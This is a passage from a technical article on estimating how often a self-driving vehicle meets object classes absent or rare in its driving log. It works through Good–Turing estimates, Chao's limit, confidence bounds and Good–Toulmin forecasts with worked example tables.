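A detector trained on a single example of a horse-drawn carriage may well miss the next one, so a team will also want to know how often the vehicle will meet classes that the log barely contains. Leaving out one encounter answers this too. The hidden encounter belongs to a class with exactly k others in the log if that class has k + 1 encounters altogether. There are f(k+1) such classes with k + 1 encounters each, so the estimated probability that the next encounter belongs to a class met exactly k times is

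(k + 1) × f(k+1) / N.

Setting k = 0 gives f1/N again. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for every k, the average of this estimate equals the average total probability of the classes met k times after N − 1 encounters. When k is 1 or more, the bias can be positive or negative. Lee and Böhme cite a proof by Juang and Lo (1994) that the size of the bias never exceeds (k + 2)/(N + 1).

The next table applies the formula to the example log. All probabilities are per million encounters.

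| Times met (k) | Classes | Estimated probability of the whole group | Estimate per class | Raw frequency per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | 12 | Unknown | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 14 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 15 | 2.14 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 12 | 2.40 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 3.00 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The formula assigns each group's encounters to the group of classes met one fewer time. The 14 encounters with classes met twice become the estimate for classes met once, and so on, while the total stays at 69. The estimate for classes the vehicle has met falls from 69 to 57 per million, and the remaining 12 go to unseen classes.

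Adding the top three rows gives the probability that the next encounter belongs to a class met fewer than three times, including never. It is 12 + 14 + 15 = 41 per million, or one such encounter in about 490 miles. This is Pal and colleagues' blind-spot mass with a threshold of three. Raw frequencies would give only 12 + 14 = 26 per million.

The estimates for single classes are much less reliable than the group totals. In the table, a class met five times gets a lower probability than a class met four times, and the class met six times gets zero because no class has seven encounters. Classes met once or twice come out slightly above their raw frequencies, though one would expect them to lose some probability to the unseen classes. These problems arise because counts as small as 12, 7 and 5 are noisy. Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good–Turing*, call the unmodified estimates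 for individual items "unusable in practice" because they are so erratic.

The formula fails for common classes. If the log contained 400,000 cars and no class with 400,001 encounters, it would give cars a probability of zero. As Wagner and colleagues point out, it would also give 40 per cent of all probability to classes met exactly 399,999 times, even if there were none. Analysts therefore use raw frequencies for common classes. One rule that Han and colleagues tested applies Good–Turing to a class met k times only if at least k classes were met k + 1 times. In the example log, it would apply to classes met up to three times. The estimate of the missing mass does not need this correction because it uses only f1 and N.

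### A lower limit on the number of unseen classes

Dividing the missing mass by the probability of a typical unseen class would give the number of unseen classes. That probability is unknown, but the table's estimate for a class seen once, 1.17 per million, can stand in for it. The result is 12 / 1.17, or about 10 unseen classes.

The resulting formula is f1² / (2 × f2), which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984. For the example log, it gives 144/14, or 10.3, so at least about ten classes are probably unseen and the richness is at least about 70. This is only a lower limit because unseen classes are on average rarer than classes seen once, so dividing by the probability of a singleton gives too few unseen classes.

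The proof rests on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Write λ = N × p for the number of encounters expected with a class. For rare classes, the average frequency counts are then very nearly

- f0: the sum of e^(−λ)
- f1: the sum of λ × e^(−λ)
- f2: half the sum of λ² × e^(−λ).

By the inequality, the square of the middle sum is at most the product of the sum in the top line and the sum of λ² × e^(−λ). So on average f1² is at most 2 × f0 × f2, which rearranges to Chao's limit. The two sides are equal only if all classes are equally probable.

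The limit can be very loose. A thousand further unseen classes, each with a probability of one in ten billion, would raise the result of Chao's formula only from 10.3 to about 10.5.

Simulations in *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model* (2023), an ecology study, show that Chao's formula gives too low a total even when probabilities differ only mildly. Each simulated community had 1,000 species. When all were equally common, a sample of 1,000 individuals contained 633 species on average, and the formula estimated a total of 1,006. When the species' abundances were drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the sample contained 572 species and the estimate was 858. In that case, the 95 per cent confidence interval included the true number in only 20 per cent of the simulated samples.

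The study proposes a correction that also uses f3 and raises Chao's figure for the unseen species by up to half. In the uneven case, its average estimate was 922 and its interval included the true value 84 per cent of the time, but its results varied nearly twice as much from sample to sample. For the example log, the corrected formula gives 15 unseen classes, and an older correction by Lanumteang and Böhning (2011), based on the same three counts, gives 19. The estimate is therefore 10, 15 or 19 unseen classes, depending on the formula, but the estimated missing mass remains 12 per million.

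### Counting by trip or kilometre

Objects that appear in batches make the estimate from single encounters too low. If a lorry sheds twenty crates and the vehicle passes them all, hiding one crate still leaves nineteen in the data, so crates never count as new even though they appeared on only one trip.

Counting by trip avoids this because it amounts to hiding a whole trip at a time. If q1 classes each appear on exactly one of T trips, hiding each trip in turn removes an average of q1/T classes per trip, which is the estimated number of new classes on the next trip.

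Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, study this version, in which each observation can belong to several classes at once. They prove that, in the worst case, no other estimator's error shrinks at a faster rate as observations accumulate. Their model assumes that each class appears on each trip with its own fixed probability, independently of the other classes. If a class appears on a trip with probability π, the average of q1/T is the sum of π × (1 − π)^(T−1) over all classes, which is the average number of classes that appear for the first time on the last of the T trips. This holds even if the classes are not independent of one another, provided the trips are independent and alike.

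Eriksson argues for this kind of counting because butterflies of one species, or of species that share a habitat, tend to turn up together, so a collector's days are more plausibly independent than the specimens. Recording only presence or absence also removes false repeats. In Eriksson's example, a group of divers surfaces and reports the same fish several times. Two test vehicles driving in convoy would likewise both report the same abandoned sofa.

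The error guarantees need a limit on how many species can turn up together. Eriksson imagines a case where all animals live in one cave, so a collector finds either every species or none, and prediction is hopeless. A travelling funfair crossing the vehicle's route would come close to this case, since a single trip could bring dozens of new classes after hundreds that brought none.

Suppose the example log consists of 400 trips of 50 miles. Each of the 12 singletons was found on one trip only. Suppose also that both encounters with two of the doubletons, and all three encounters with one of the classes met three times, fell within a single trip. Then q1 = 12 + 2 + 1 = 15, and

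15 / 400 = 0.0375 new classes per trip,

or one in about 1,330 miles, against one new encounter in about 1,700 miles when counting single encounters. Counting by trip can never give a lower rate per mile, because every singleton is necessarily confined to one trip.

If the team used kilometres instead, the count would lie between 12 and 15, since a class found in only one kilometre is also found on only one trip. But neighbouring kilometres often share the same roadworks or street market, so they are less independent than trips. A trip or a whole day is probably the safer unit.

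### Estimators that improve on f1/N

Removing the bias does little to reduce the error. Lee and Böhme show that the average missing mass equals f1/N minus a correction based on f2, plus one based on f3, and so on with alternating signs, apart from a remainder that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. The f2 term is the bias calculated above. An estimator that keeps all the corrections has almost no bias, but in a test with 100 equally likely classes and 100 draws, its mean squared error was 0.00235, the same as that of f1/N, because nearly all the error came from chance.

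Lee and Böhme therefore looked for estimators that vary less. The average missing mass can be written in many equivalent ways, using frequency counts from the whole sample and from its earlier parts, and each way suggests a different estimator. To find the one with the lowest expected squared error, they use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the best candidates and keeps the improvements. Calculating this error requires the true class probabilities, which are unknown, so they substitute a rough distribution built from Good–Turing estimates and Chao's formula. This means the search starts from the estimates it is supposed to improve on.

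They tested the method on six artificial distributions with 100 classes, taking 100 samples from each. The table shows the averages over the six.

| Sample size | Mean squared error, as a share of Good–Turing's | Chance of a smaller error than Good–Turing's |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (half the number of classes) | 76% | 89% |
| 100 (equal to it) | 79% | 93% |
| 200 (twice as many) | 87% | 93% |

A squared error that is 80 per cent of Good–Turing's means that the typical error is only about a tenth smaller. The advantage shrinks with more data. When Lee and Böhme applied estimators found on samples of 100 to samples two, five and ten times as large, the squared error was between 91 and 100 per cent of Good–Turing's. On data about which character speaks in Shakespeare's plays, it was 71 per cent with 100 draws and 98 per cent with 500.

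The example log has more than 16,000 encounters per class, far more than any of these tests had, so the 80 per cent figure does not apply to it. The search took about a minute on samples of up to 200, and Lee and Böhme warn that the computation needed to score a candidate rises steeply with sample size.

A simpler estimator by Amichai Painsky (2023) combines f1 and f2 with weights chosen to limit the worst possible error. In Lee and Böhme's comparison, its squared error was typically 10 per cent higher than that of their own method but lower than Good–Turing's. On the most uneven distribution with 200 classes, its error was lower than their method's at all three sample sizes. Road objects are probably very unevenly distributed too, so Painsky's formula may be the better one to try first.

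Two newer methods need information that a driving log does not provide. The method in *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence* (Braams, 2026) assumes that drawing a class reveals its probability relative to the other classes drawn, as happens in simulations in statistical physics. An analyst can then replace the number of classes seen once, which depends on luck, with the number expected given which classes appeared. Vehicle registrations might supply relative probabilities for some kinds of lorry, but no register covers mattresses or loose animals.

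The method of Han and colleagues estimates the probability of every class, not just the missing mass. It finds the overall spread of class probabilities that best explains all the counts and uses it to adjust each count. A class met more often always gets a higher probability, so the reversals in the table above cannot happen. In simulations with 10,000 classes and samples of 1,000 to 50,000, the method was more accurate than a modified Good–Turing estimator on most distributions. On heavy-tailed distributions, Good–Turing was more accurate with small samples but less accurate with large ones. However, the calculation includes classes with no observations, so the analyst has to know how many classes exist, and nobody knows that number for road objects.

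Han and colleagues also tried learning the spread of word probabilities from the whole of *Hamlet* and using it to estimate word frequencies in Shakespeare's 38 other plays from a 20 per cent sample of each. This beat the modified Good–Turing estimator on 32 of the plays, and on 18 it beat their own method applied to the sample alone. The spread learned from *Hamlet* did not work on *The Lord of the Rings*. Nobody seems to have tried this with driving data, but a large log from one city might similarly sharpen the estimates for a small log from a city with similar traffic. It might mislead a team working where the traffic is different.

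## Putting an upper limit on the missing mass

The Good–Turing estimate for the example log is 12 per million encounters. A safety argument also needs an upper limit that the true missing mass is unlikely to exceed. For this log, published methods give limits from about 20 to more than 100,000 per million, depending mostly on their assumptions about the classes that exist.

### The standard error

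The usual calculation assumes that the number of encounters with each class follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent rare events happen in a given stretch. As in the derivation of Chao's limit, a class with λ = N × p expected encounters is met zero times, once or twice with probabilities e^(−λ), λ × e^(−λ) and ½ × λ² × e^(−λ).

Multiplying by N turns the estimate f1/N into f1 and the missing mass into the sum of λ over the unseen classes. Each class then adds one of these amounts to the difference between the two:

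- 1 if the log contains it exactly once
- −λ if the log does not contain it
- 0 if the log contains it more than once.

The average amount is λe^(−λ) − λe^(−λ) = 0. The average of its square is λe^(−λ) + λ²e^(−λ), which is the chance of meeting the class once plus twice the chance of meeting it twice. Poisson counts of different classes are independent, so the squares add up, and dividing by N² gives

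mean squared error = (average f1 + 2 × average f2) / N².

Replacing the averages with the log's counts of 12 singletons and 7 doubletons gives a variance of 26 per trillion and a standard error of about 5.1 per million. Adding 1.96 standard errors to the estimate gives a rough 95 per cent upper confidence limit of 22 per million, or one encounter with an unseen class every 910 miles.

Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, point out that the missing mass is an unusual target for a confidence interval because it differs from one sample to the next. The 95 per cent therefore means that if a team recorded many logs of this length and computed an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals should contain the missing mass of their own log.

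A test on real text suggests that the limit can be too low. Chang and colleagues randomly split the tweets of each of two celebrities into halves, computed intervals from one half and checked them against the other. The intervals mostly worked for words that appeared in the first half, but the second half had more words absent from the first than the interval allowed. One explanation they offer is that people mention some names and topics in a single tweet and never again. Objects on the road also come in batches, so 22 per million may be too low for a real log.

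The limit also accounts only for random sampling variation. Allowing for objects that the searches missed raises it further, to 29 per million at the 75 per cent detection rate in the earlier two-search example.

### Logs with few or no singletons

If a log has no singletons and no doubletons, the formula gives an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero. Counting labelled boxes in nuScenes has this result. (Doubletons alone prevent the collapse. With no singletons and seven doubletons, the upper limit would be 7.3 per million.)

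A zero-width interval can easily be wrong. In one simulation, Chang and colleagues took 100 samples of ten million draws from about 32 billion equally likely classes and estimated the total probability of the classes drawn exactly three times. The interval had zero width in every sample and missed the true value in 18 of them.

Chang and colleagues propose a second interval, which treats the number of singletons as a single Poisson count and finds how large its average could plausibly be. If the average were 3.7 singletons, a log would contain none only 2.5 per cent of the time. A log of a million encounters without singletons therefore has an upper limit of 3.7 per million, or one new-class encounter in about 5,400 miles. For the 12 singletons of the example log, the interval runs from 6.2 to 21 per million. It leaves out the variation in the missing mass itself, so it suits logs with few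 doubletons. Chang and colleagues suggest using it when f1 + 2f2 is below 4 and the standard error otherwise. This rule gave the best coverage in most of their simulations, though they chose the threshold by trial.

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, change the estimate instead of the interval. They measure how fragile a Good–Turing estimate is by the share of the recorded classes' total probability that belongs to singletons. The more fragile the estimate, the further they move it towards 0.5, the least committed value a probability can take:

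log-odds of the new estimate = a/(1 + a) × log-odds of f1/N, where a = 100 × e^(−fragility).

On artificial samples of 25 to 1,000 observations, the new estimate had about the same error as Good–Turing's and was more stable than several other estimators. Good–Turing sometimes did better when a few classes dominated and the rest were each rare, which is probably how object types are distributed in traffic.

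The method raises the estimate for the example log only slightly, from 12 to 13.4 per million. Singletons hold about 14 millionths of the probability in that log, so the fragility is almost zero. Even the highest possible fragility would raise the estimate only to 16, well below the upper limit of 22. An estimate of zero would stay at zero. The measure was built for small samples, and it does not reflect how an estimate from a million encounters can still depend on twelve classes.

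### Limits that hold for any set of classes

Both intervals are approximations, and their accuracy depends on how probability is spread over the classes. Distribution-free limits hold for any spread and any log length, provided that the encounters are independent and the class probabilities do not change.

*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) gives a short derivation of such a limit. Replacing one encounter in the log changes the counts of at most two classes, so the number of singletons, f1, changes by at most 2 and f1/N by at most 2/N. McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to quantities that no single observation can change by much, then shows that f1/N falls below its average by at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/N), except with probability δ. The analyst chooses δ, the accepted chance of being wrong (0.05 for 95 per cent confidence).

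The missing mass needs a different proof because one encounter can change it a lot. If the log loses its only encounter with a class of probability 0.1, the missing mass rises by 0.1. McAllester and Ortiz (2003) used the fact that when a log misses one class, it is slightly less likely to miss any other, since every encounter must belong to some class. Their result, which Mourtada (2026) restates in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass exceeds its average by at most √(ln(1/δ)/N).

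For a million encounters at 95 per cent confidence, √(ln(1/δ)/N) is about 0.0017, more than 140 times the estimate. A full limit has to allow for both errors, and splitting the 5 per cent evenly between them gives 0.0046, or 4,600 per million encounters.

Chang and colleagues reproduce two other distribution-free limits. McAllester and Schapire (2000) published the earliest, and Favaro and Naulet (2024) a recent one that uses the number of different classes in the log. Applying the formulas to the example log gives these results at 95 per cent confidence:

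| Method | Upper limit per million encounters | Miles per encounter with an unseen class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 22 | 910 |
| Favaro and Naulet | 290 | 69 |
| McDiarmid's inequality with McAllester and Ortiz | 4,600 | 4 |
| McAllester and Schapire | 105,000 | 0.2 |

The square-root limits are so high because they have to cover the worst case. According to Skorski, the error of the Good–Turing estimate is largest when about 1.17 million equally likely classes exist for a million encounters, so the vehicle meets each one 0.85 times on average. The typical error is then about 0.0008. A log from such a road would contain over 400,000 singletons, whereas the example log has 60 classes in all. Favaro and Naulet's limit is much lower because it takes that count into account. It assumes nothing about the classes the vehicle has not met, so a team that can't justify any such assumption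 can still defend a figure of 290 per million.

Limits of this kind also assume that the team fixed its classes before reading the log. A team breaks this assumption if it notices several odd trailers and then decides to report the missing mass for trailers alone. *A Unified Framework* extends the limit to such choices by adding a penalty. The penalty grows with the amount of information the choice contains about the log, and it is zero when the team chose in advance.

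### Sharper limits from 2026

Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, extend the idea of leaving out one encounter at a time. They compare the sets of classes still unseen after N, N − 1 and N − 2 encounters. If dropping one or two encounters hardly changes the probability of the unseen set, the leave-one-out estimate must be close to the truth. For the missing mass, they show that the mean squared error is at most 5/(N − 2), whatever the classes are. For the example log, this means a typical error of at most 0.0022. They note that Robbins had already proved a better limit of 1/N, which gives 0.001. Their method is more useful when few classes exist, and it assumes that encounters are independent and that their order does not matter.

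Mourtada studies how far the missing mass can rise above its average. An earlier limit by Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian puts the excess at no more than

(√(2D ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ)) / N,

where D is the average number of classes that the log contains at least twice. The example log has 48 such classes, which makes the excess about 20 per million. Cars and traffic lights count towards D although no log of this length would miss them, and this can make the limit too high. Mourtada removes D and leaves an excess of order ln(1/δ)/N. That order is usually the best possible, because a single class with a probability of 3 per million has a 5 per cent chance of staying out of a million encounters. (*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) deals with the most probable single unseen class.)

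Mourtada's result assumes only independent draws from a finite number of classes, but its constants are very large. At 95 per cent confidence, the term in ln(1/δ) alone is 0.034 for the example log, about twenty times the excess that McAllester and Ortiz allow. The term falls below that excess only after about 400 million encounters, or 8 million miles.

### Why no method can promise a fixed relative accuracy

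A team might prefer a relative guarantee, such as an estimate within 10 per cent of the true missing mass. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can achieve every relative accuracy for every set of classes, however much data it has.

The proof starts from classes that each have half the probability of the one before. It splits every class except the most common into a pair, one with a quarter of the class's probability and the other with three quarters. Suppose a log contains one member of some pair and everything more common than that pair, but not the other member or anything rarer. The analyst cannot tell whether the absent member is the more common or the rarer of the two. If the pair holds four units of probability, all the rarer pairs together also hold four, so the missing mass is either five units or seven. Any method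 gives the same estimate in both cases because the log is the same, so the estimate must be off by at least a sixth of the true value in one of them.

Logs like this occur with probability at least 2 in 10,000 at infinitely many sample sizes. The proof therefore rules out only guarantees that hold with very high confidence, though Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the best constants.

The difficulty disappears if class probabilities fall slowly enough. With a power-law tail, the number of singletons keeps growing as the log gets longer, and the relative error of the Good–Turing estimate shrinks towards zero, as Ohannessian and Dahleh proved in 2012. When each class is half as probable as the last, a log has on average about 1.4 singletons at any length, and the estimate's typical error stays larger than the missing mass itself.

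In the example log, the standard error is 42 per cent of the estimate. Reducing it to 10 per cent would take about 217 singletons, if doubletons rose in proportion. More driving will produce that many only if new classes keep appearing, so the relative error is easiest to reduce where they do so most persistently. Without evidence about the tail, the limit in a safety argument should be given as a rate, not as a percentage error.

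### If at most K classes exist

An assumption about the number of classes gives a limit that does not depend on singletons at all. The average missing mass is the sum of p × (1 − p)^N over all classes. Chatterjee and colleagues show that each term is largest when p = 1/(N + 1), where it is at most 1/(eN), with e about 2.718. If at most K classes exist, the sum has at most K terms, so

average missing mass ≤ K / (eN).

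With K = 100 and a million encounters, this is 0.000037, or 37 per million. The limit applies to the average over many logs. Adding Ben-Hamou and colleagues' excess, with D replaced by its largest possible value K, gives a limit for a single log:

| K | Limit on the average, per million | 95 per cent limit for one log, per million | Miles per encounter with an unseen class, at the 95 per cent limit |
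|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 64 | 311 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 448 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 3,679 | 3,927 | 5 |

Favaro and Naulet's limit of 290 per million does not depend on the number of object types, K, so assuming a value for K helps with this log only if K is below about 600. Chatterjee and colleagues also give a version for few types, with a mean squared error of at most 4K/(N − 2)². With K = 100, the typical error is at most 20 per million, compared with about 9 in Skorski's worst case.

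K has to count the classes already in the log as well as the missing ones. Suppose cars make up nearly all encounters and 100 rare classes each have a probability of one in a million. A log of a million encounters will miss about 37 of the rare classes, so the missing mass is about 37 per million. An analyst who subtracted the 63 rare classes found and used K = 37 would get a limit of 14 per million, which is below the actual missing mass.

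Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield published the same formula for software in 1996. If a program starts with K faults and engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, the average failure rate after the program has run for time T is at most K/(eT). An unseen class corresponds to a fault that has not yet caused a failure. A software company can estimate K from the number of faults per thousand lines of code in its earlier programs.

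Nobody has a comparable figure for a public road, and one cannot be derived from the log, for the reason Efron and Thisted gave about Shakespeare's vocabulary. Authorities keep lists of traffic signs and approved vehicle types, but not of lost cargo, escaped animals or home-made trailers. A port or mine operator, who controls what enters the site, could perhaps justify a figure.

A team can also fix K by definition, with a rule that assigns every object to a cell. For example, five sizes, four kinds of movement and five degrees of hardness make 100 cells, so K is 100 on any road. The limit then applies to cells missing from the log, and a mattress and a hay bale may share a cell. That is acceptable if the two pass the earlier test for belonging to one class, which the team can check.

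## Forecasting how new classes appear as mileage grows

The estimates and limits so far describe the example log at 20,000 miles. As a team records more miles, it will meet some of the missing classes, and those that remain will mostly be rarer. How quickly the missing mass falls depends on how frequency varies among the road's rare classes, which the frequency counts show only in part.

### Why the missing mass can only fall

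If class probabilities stay fixed, so that no new kind of object enters traffic, the missing mass of a growing log never rises, because a class stays seen once the vehicle has met it. Its average after N encounters is the sum of p × (1 − p)^N over all classes, where p is the class's probability. This average falls with every encounter, because each one multiplies every class's term by 1 − p.

The estimate f1/N is less smooth. If the next encounter in the example log belonged to a new class, the number of singletons would rise from 12 to 13 and the estimate from 12 to 13 per million, even though seeing that class would reduce the true missing mass. A team that recomputes the estimate every week should expect such jumps.

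The counts also show how fast the missing mass is falling now. One more encounter lowers it by about 2 × f2 / N² on average, which is also the bias of the Good–Turing estimate. Relative to the estimated missing mass, f1/N, this means that 1 per cent more driving lowers the missing mass by about 2 × f2 / f1 per cent, which is 14/12, or about 1.2 per cent, in the example log. That figure applies to the next few hundred miles. Forecasting further ahead requires assumptions about classes too rare to have appeared.

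### Finite lists and power-law tails

If the road has finitely many classes, the rate at which new ones appear eventually falls exponentially. By then only the rarest class, with probability p, is still likely to be missing, and its contribution to the rate shrinks like e^(−Np). If that class has a probability of one in ten billion, it turns up about once in 200 million miles, so the exponential fall starts only after several hundred million miles.

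The usual alternative is a power law, in which the supply of rare classes never runs out. The number of classes with a probability above x is then about c × x^(−α), where c is a constant and α is the tail index, a number between 0 and 1. Lowering x tenfold multiplies the number of classes by 10^α, which is 1.6 for α = 0.2 and 6.3 for α = 0.8. The rate of novelty follows in four steps:

1. After N encounters, the log contains most classes with a probability above 1/N and few of the rarer ones. The number of classes seen, C, therefore grows in proportion to N^α.
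2. The slope of that curve, the number of new classes per further encounter, is α × C / N.
3. An encounter adds a new class exactly when it belongs to an unseen one, so this slope is also the missing mass. It falls in proportion to N^(α−1).
4. Setting the Good–Turing estimate, f1/N, equal to α × C / N gives α = f1/C, the share of recorded classes that are singletons.

Eriksson recommends this share as the estimate of α and says Corbet had already noticed that it seemed to stay constant as he collected more butterflies. The share is 118/620, or 0.19, in Corbet's table, 0.46 in Shakespeare's vocabulary, and 12/60, or 0.2, in the example log.

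The rule for assigning objects to classes also affects α. If it sorts every object into one of 100 cells, the number of classes is finite, so the rate of new classes eventually falls exponentially. With free descriptions, names that occur only once keep appearing for a long time.

### The example log at two million miles

The table extends the example log to 100 times its present length under three assumptions, all of which match today's estimate of one novel encounter in about 1,700 miles. The first results column is based on ten equally rare missing classes, each with a probability of 1.17 per million, as in the derivation of Chao's lower limit. The other two use the power law, under which the missing mass falls from its present value as N^(α−1).

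| Total miles recorded | Ten equally rare classes missing | Tail index 0.2 | Tail index 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| 40,000 | 5,400 | 2,900 | 1,900 |
| 200,000 | 60 million | 10,500 | 2,600 |
| 2,000,000 | Practically never | 66,000 | 4,200 |

(Miles per encounter with an unseen class.)

With a hundred times as much data, new classes appear about 40 times less often if α = 0.2, but only two and a half times less often if α = 0.8. The choice of tail therefore affects this forecast far more than the roughly 40 per cent error in today's estimate does.

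### How well sixty classes can fix the tail index

If the power law holds for all 60 classes, the estimate of α = 0.2 is fairly precise. Treating each class as a separate trial with a one-in-five chance of being a singleton gives a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 60), or about 0.05. The 95 per cent range for α is therefore 0.1 to 0.3, and the forecast at two million miles ranges from one novel encounter in 105,000 miles to one in 42,000.

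The estimate of α improves slowly with more driving. Eriksson proves that its error shrinks in proportion to N^(−α/2), or equivalently to one over the square root of the number of classes seen. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many classes. With α = 0.2, a log needs about 1,000 times the mileage to contain that many, or 20 million miles.

The bigger problem is that α describes the rarest classes, and half of the 60 are things like cars and traffic lights that any log would contain. The counts of rare classes provide a separate check, because a power law predicts (1 − α)/2 doubletons for each singleton. For twelve singletons, that is about five doubletons if α is 0.2 and about one if α is 0.8. The log has seven, so an α of 0.8 is very unlikely at the scale of this log.

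A heavy tail could still begin just below that scale. For example, a road might have 30 common classes, 26 rarer ones that a vehicle would meet an average of 2.2 times each in a million encounters, and a separate group of unusual classes, with a tail index of 0.8, that has so far contributed six classes met once. A log from this road would contain, on average, 12.3 classes met once, 7.6 met twice, 5.4 met three times and 2.9 met four times, which is close to the example log's counts of 12, 7, 5 and 3.

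On the imagined road, all 26 rarer classes would be in the log by two million miles. Only the oddities would still be new, and the vehicle would meet one about every 8,400 miles. A plain power law with α = 0.2, the simple ratio 12/60, predicts one every 66,000 miles. Both forecasts fit today's counts equally well, and they would still be hard to tell apart after another 20,000 miles. By 200,000 miles the difference would be clear, with about 38 singletons on the imagined road and 19 under the power law. A forecast for a hundred times the present mileage is therefore mostly an assumption, but it could be tested with a log ten times as long as today's.

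### Counting the new classes in the next stretch of driving

Good and Toulmin published a forecast in 1956 that needs no assumption about the tail, provided the next stretch of driving is no longer than the log. Let t be the length of the further driving as a fraction of the log. A class with λ expected encounters in the log is missing from it with probability e^(−λ) and then appears in the further driving with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). Expanding the second factor gives

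e^(−λ) × (tλ − t²λ²/2 + t³λ³/6 − …).

Summed over all classes, e^(−λ) × λ is the average number of singletons, e^(−λ) × λ²/2 the average number of doubletons, and so on. The expected number of new classes is therefore

f1 × t − f2 × t² + f3 × t³ − f4 × t⁴ + …

For a single further encounter, the formula reduces to the Good–Turing estimate, as *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) notes. If Corbet had repeated his two years in Malaya, t would be 1 and the forecast would be 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …, or 75 new species. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016) retell that example in *A Bird in the Hand Is Worth log n in the Bush* and prove that the formula is the only estimator of the number of new classes that is unbiased for every set of class probabilities.

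Half as many miles again, or 10,000, makes t = 0.5 for the example log:

6 − 1.75 + 0.625 − 0.188 + 0.063 − 0.016 = 4.7 new classes.

Eriksson supplies the first prediction interval with a proof behind it. The variance of the error is about the forecast itself plus the sum of fk × t^(2k), which here makes a standard error of 2.9. The team should expect anything from no new classes to about ten. (The proof needs large counts, so the range is only approximate.)

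For a doubling of the log, the rare classes give 12 − 7 + 5 − 3 + 2 − 1 = 8 new classes. The 30 common classes now matter too, because t^k is 1 for every k. Each adds one to the estimate if its count is odd and subtracts one if it is even. Leaving them out removes this noise and reduces accuracy only slightly. The calculation for Corbet likewise leaves out species he caught more than 15 times.

### Beyond a doubling

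Past a doubling the powers of t grow with each term. For 40,000 further miles, t is 2 and the example log gives

24 − 28 + 40 − 48 + 64 − 64 = −12,

a negative number of new classes, even with the common classes left out. A class with 20 encounters would change the total by about a million. The formula is still right on average over many logs, but for any one log it is useless, because whether a class happened to turn up five times or six shifts the answer by 96.

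Stopping the sum early doesn't help, since the running total jumps from 24 to −4 to 36 and so on. Orlitsky and colleagues instead stop it at a random term and average over the stopping points. Stopping at an odd term tends to make the forecast too high and stopping at an even one too low, so the errors largely cancel. In practice this multiplies the term for classes met k times by the probability that the random stop comes at k or later. Their recommended stop is the number of successes in m trials, each with a success probability of 2/(t + 2), where

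m = ½ × log₃(N × t² / (t − 1)), rounded up.

For the example log with t = 2, m is 7 and the success probability is ½. The six terms become 23.8, −26.3, 30.9, −24, 14.5 and −4, and the forecast is 15 new classes. Efron and Thisted's older remedy, which is the same method with a success probability of 1/(t + 1), gives about 14.

The next table compares these forecasts with those from the three assumptions about the tail.

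| Further miles | Good–Toulmin | Smoothed Good–Toulmin | Ten equally rare classes | Tail index 0.2 | Tail index 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 | Not needed | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| 20,000 | 8 | Not needed | 7.1 | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| 40,000 | −12 | 15 | 9.3 | 14.7 | 21.1 |

For mileage up to double the current total, the forecast hardly depends on the shape of the tail. At 40,000 miles the smoothed forecast is close to the figure for α = 0.2, but Eriksson's variance formula gives it a standard error of 26 classes, larger than the forecast. An upper bound is more informative. The missing mass cannot rise, so two million further encounters at 12 per million will include, on average, at most 24 with classes now unseen, and therefore at most 24 new classes.

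Orlitsky and colleagues prove that smoothing can forecast up to a multiple of the log's length proportional to the logarithm of N, and that no method can forecast further for every set of classes. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, but the proof does not fix the constant that multiplies it. Their guarantee also measures the error relative to the largest possible number of new classes, which is one per encounter. Ignoring the unspecified constant, for t = 2 it allows an error of about 26,000 classes on the example log, so it is no use to a team whose log has 60 classes.

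Tests on real distributions are more useful. Eriksson drew samples of 1,000 observations from several of them and checked how often a nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true number of new classes. For the words of *Hamlet*, the interval around the smoothed forecast contained the true number 86 per cent of the time when the further sample was twice as long as the first, and 15 per cent of the time when it was five times as long. Eriksson's own estimator, which a computer search tunes to keep the worst-case error small, reached about 95 per cent in both cases. Its code is public, and it is the natural choice for forecasts between two and roughly ten times the length of a log.

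Forecasting further out requires a power law or a similar assumption. Under a power law, the forecast is C × ((1 + t)^α − 1), with α = f1/C. On real data, Eriksson's plain ratio f1/C fairly consistently beat the more elaborate estimator of α in Favaro and Naulet (2021), *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations*. For the example log at two million miles, the forecast is 91 new classes, and Eriksson's interval runs from about 20 to 160.

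Even this depends on N^(α/2) being large compared with the logarithm of t. With a million encounters and α = 0.2, N^(α/2) is 4.0 and the logarithm of 99 is 4.6, so the two-million-mile forecast goes slightly beyond what the theory supports, even on a road that follows a power law exactly. In Eriksson's experiments, the power-law forecasts were not clearly better than the others at long range.

### The rate per mile and the number per day

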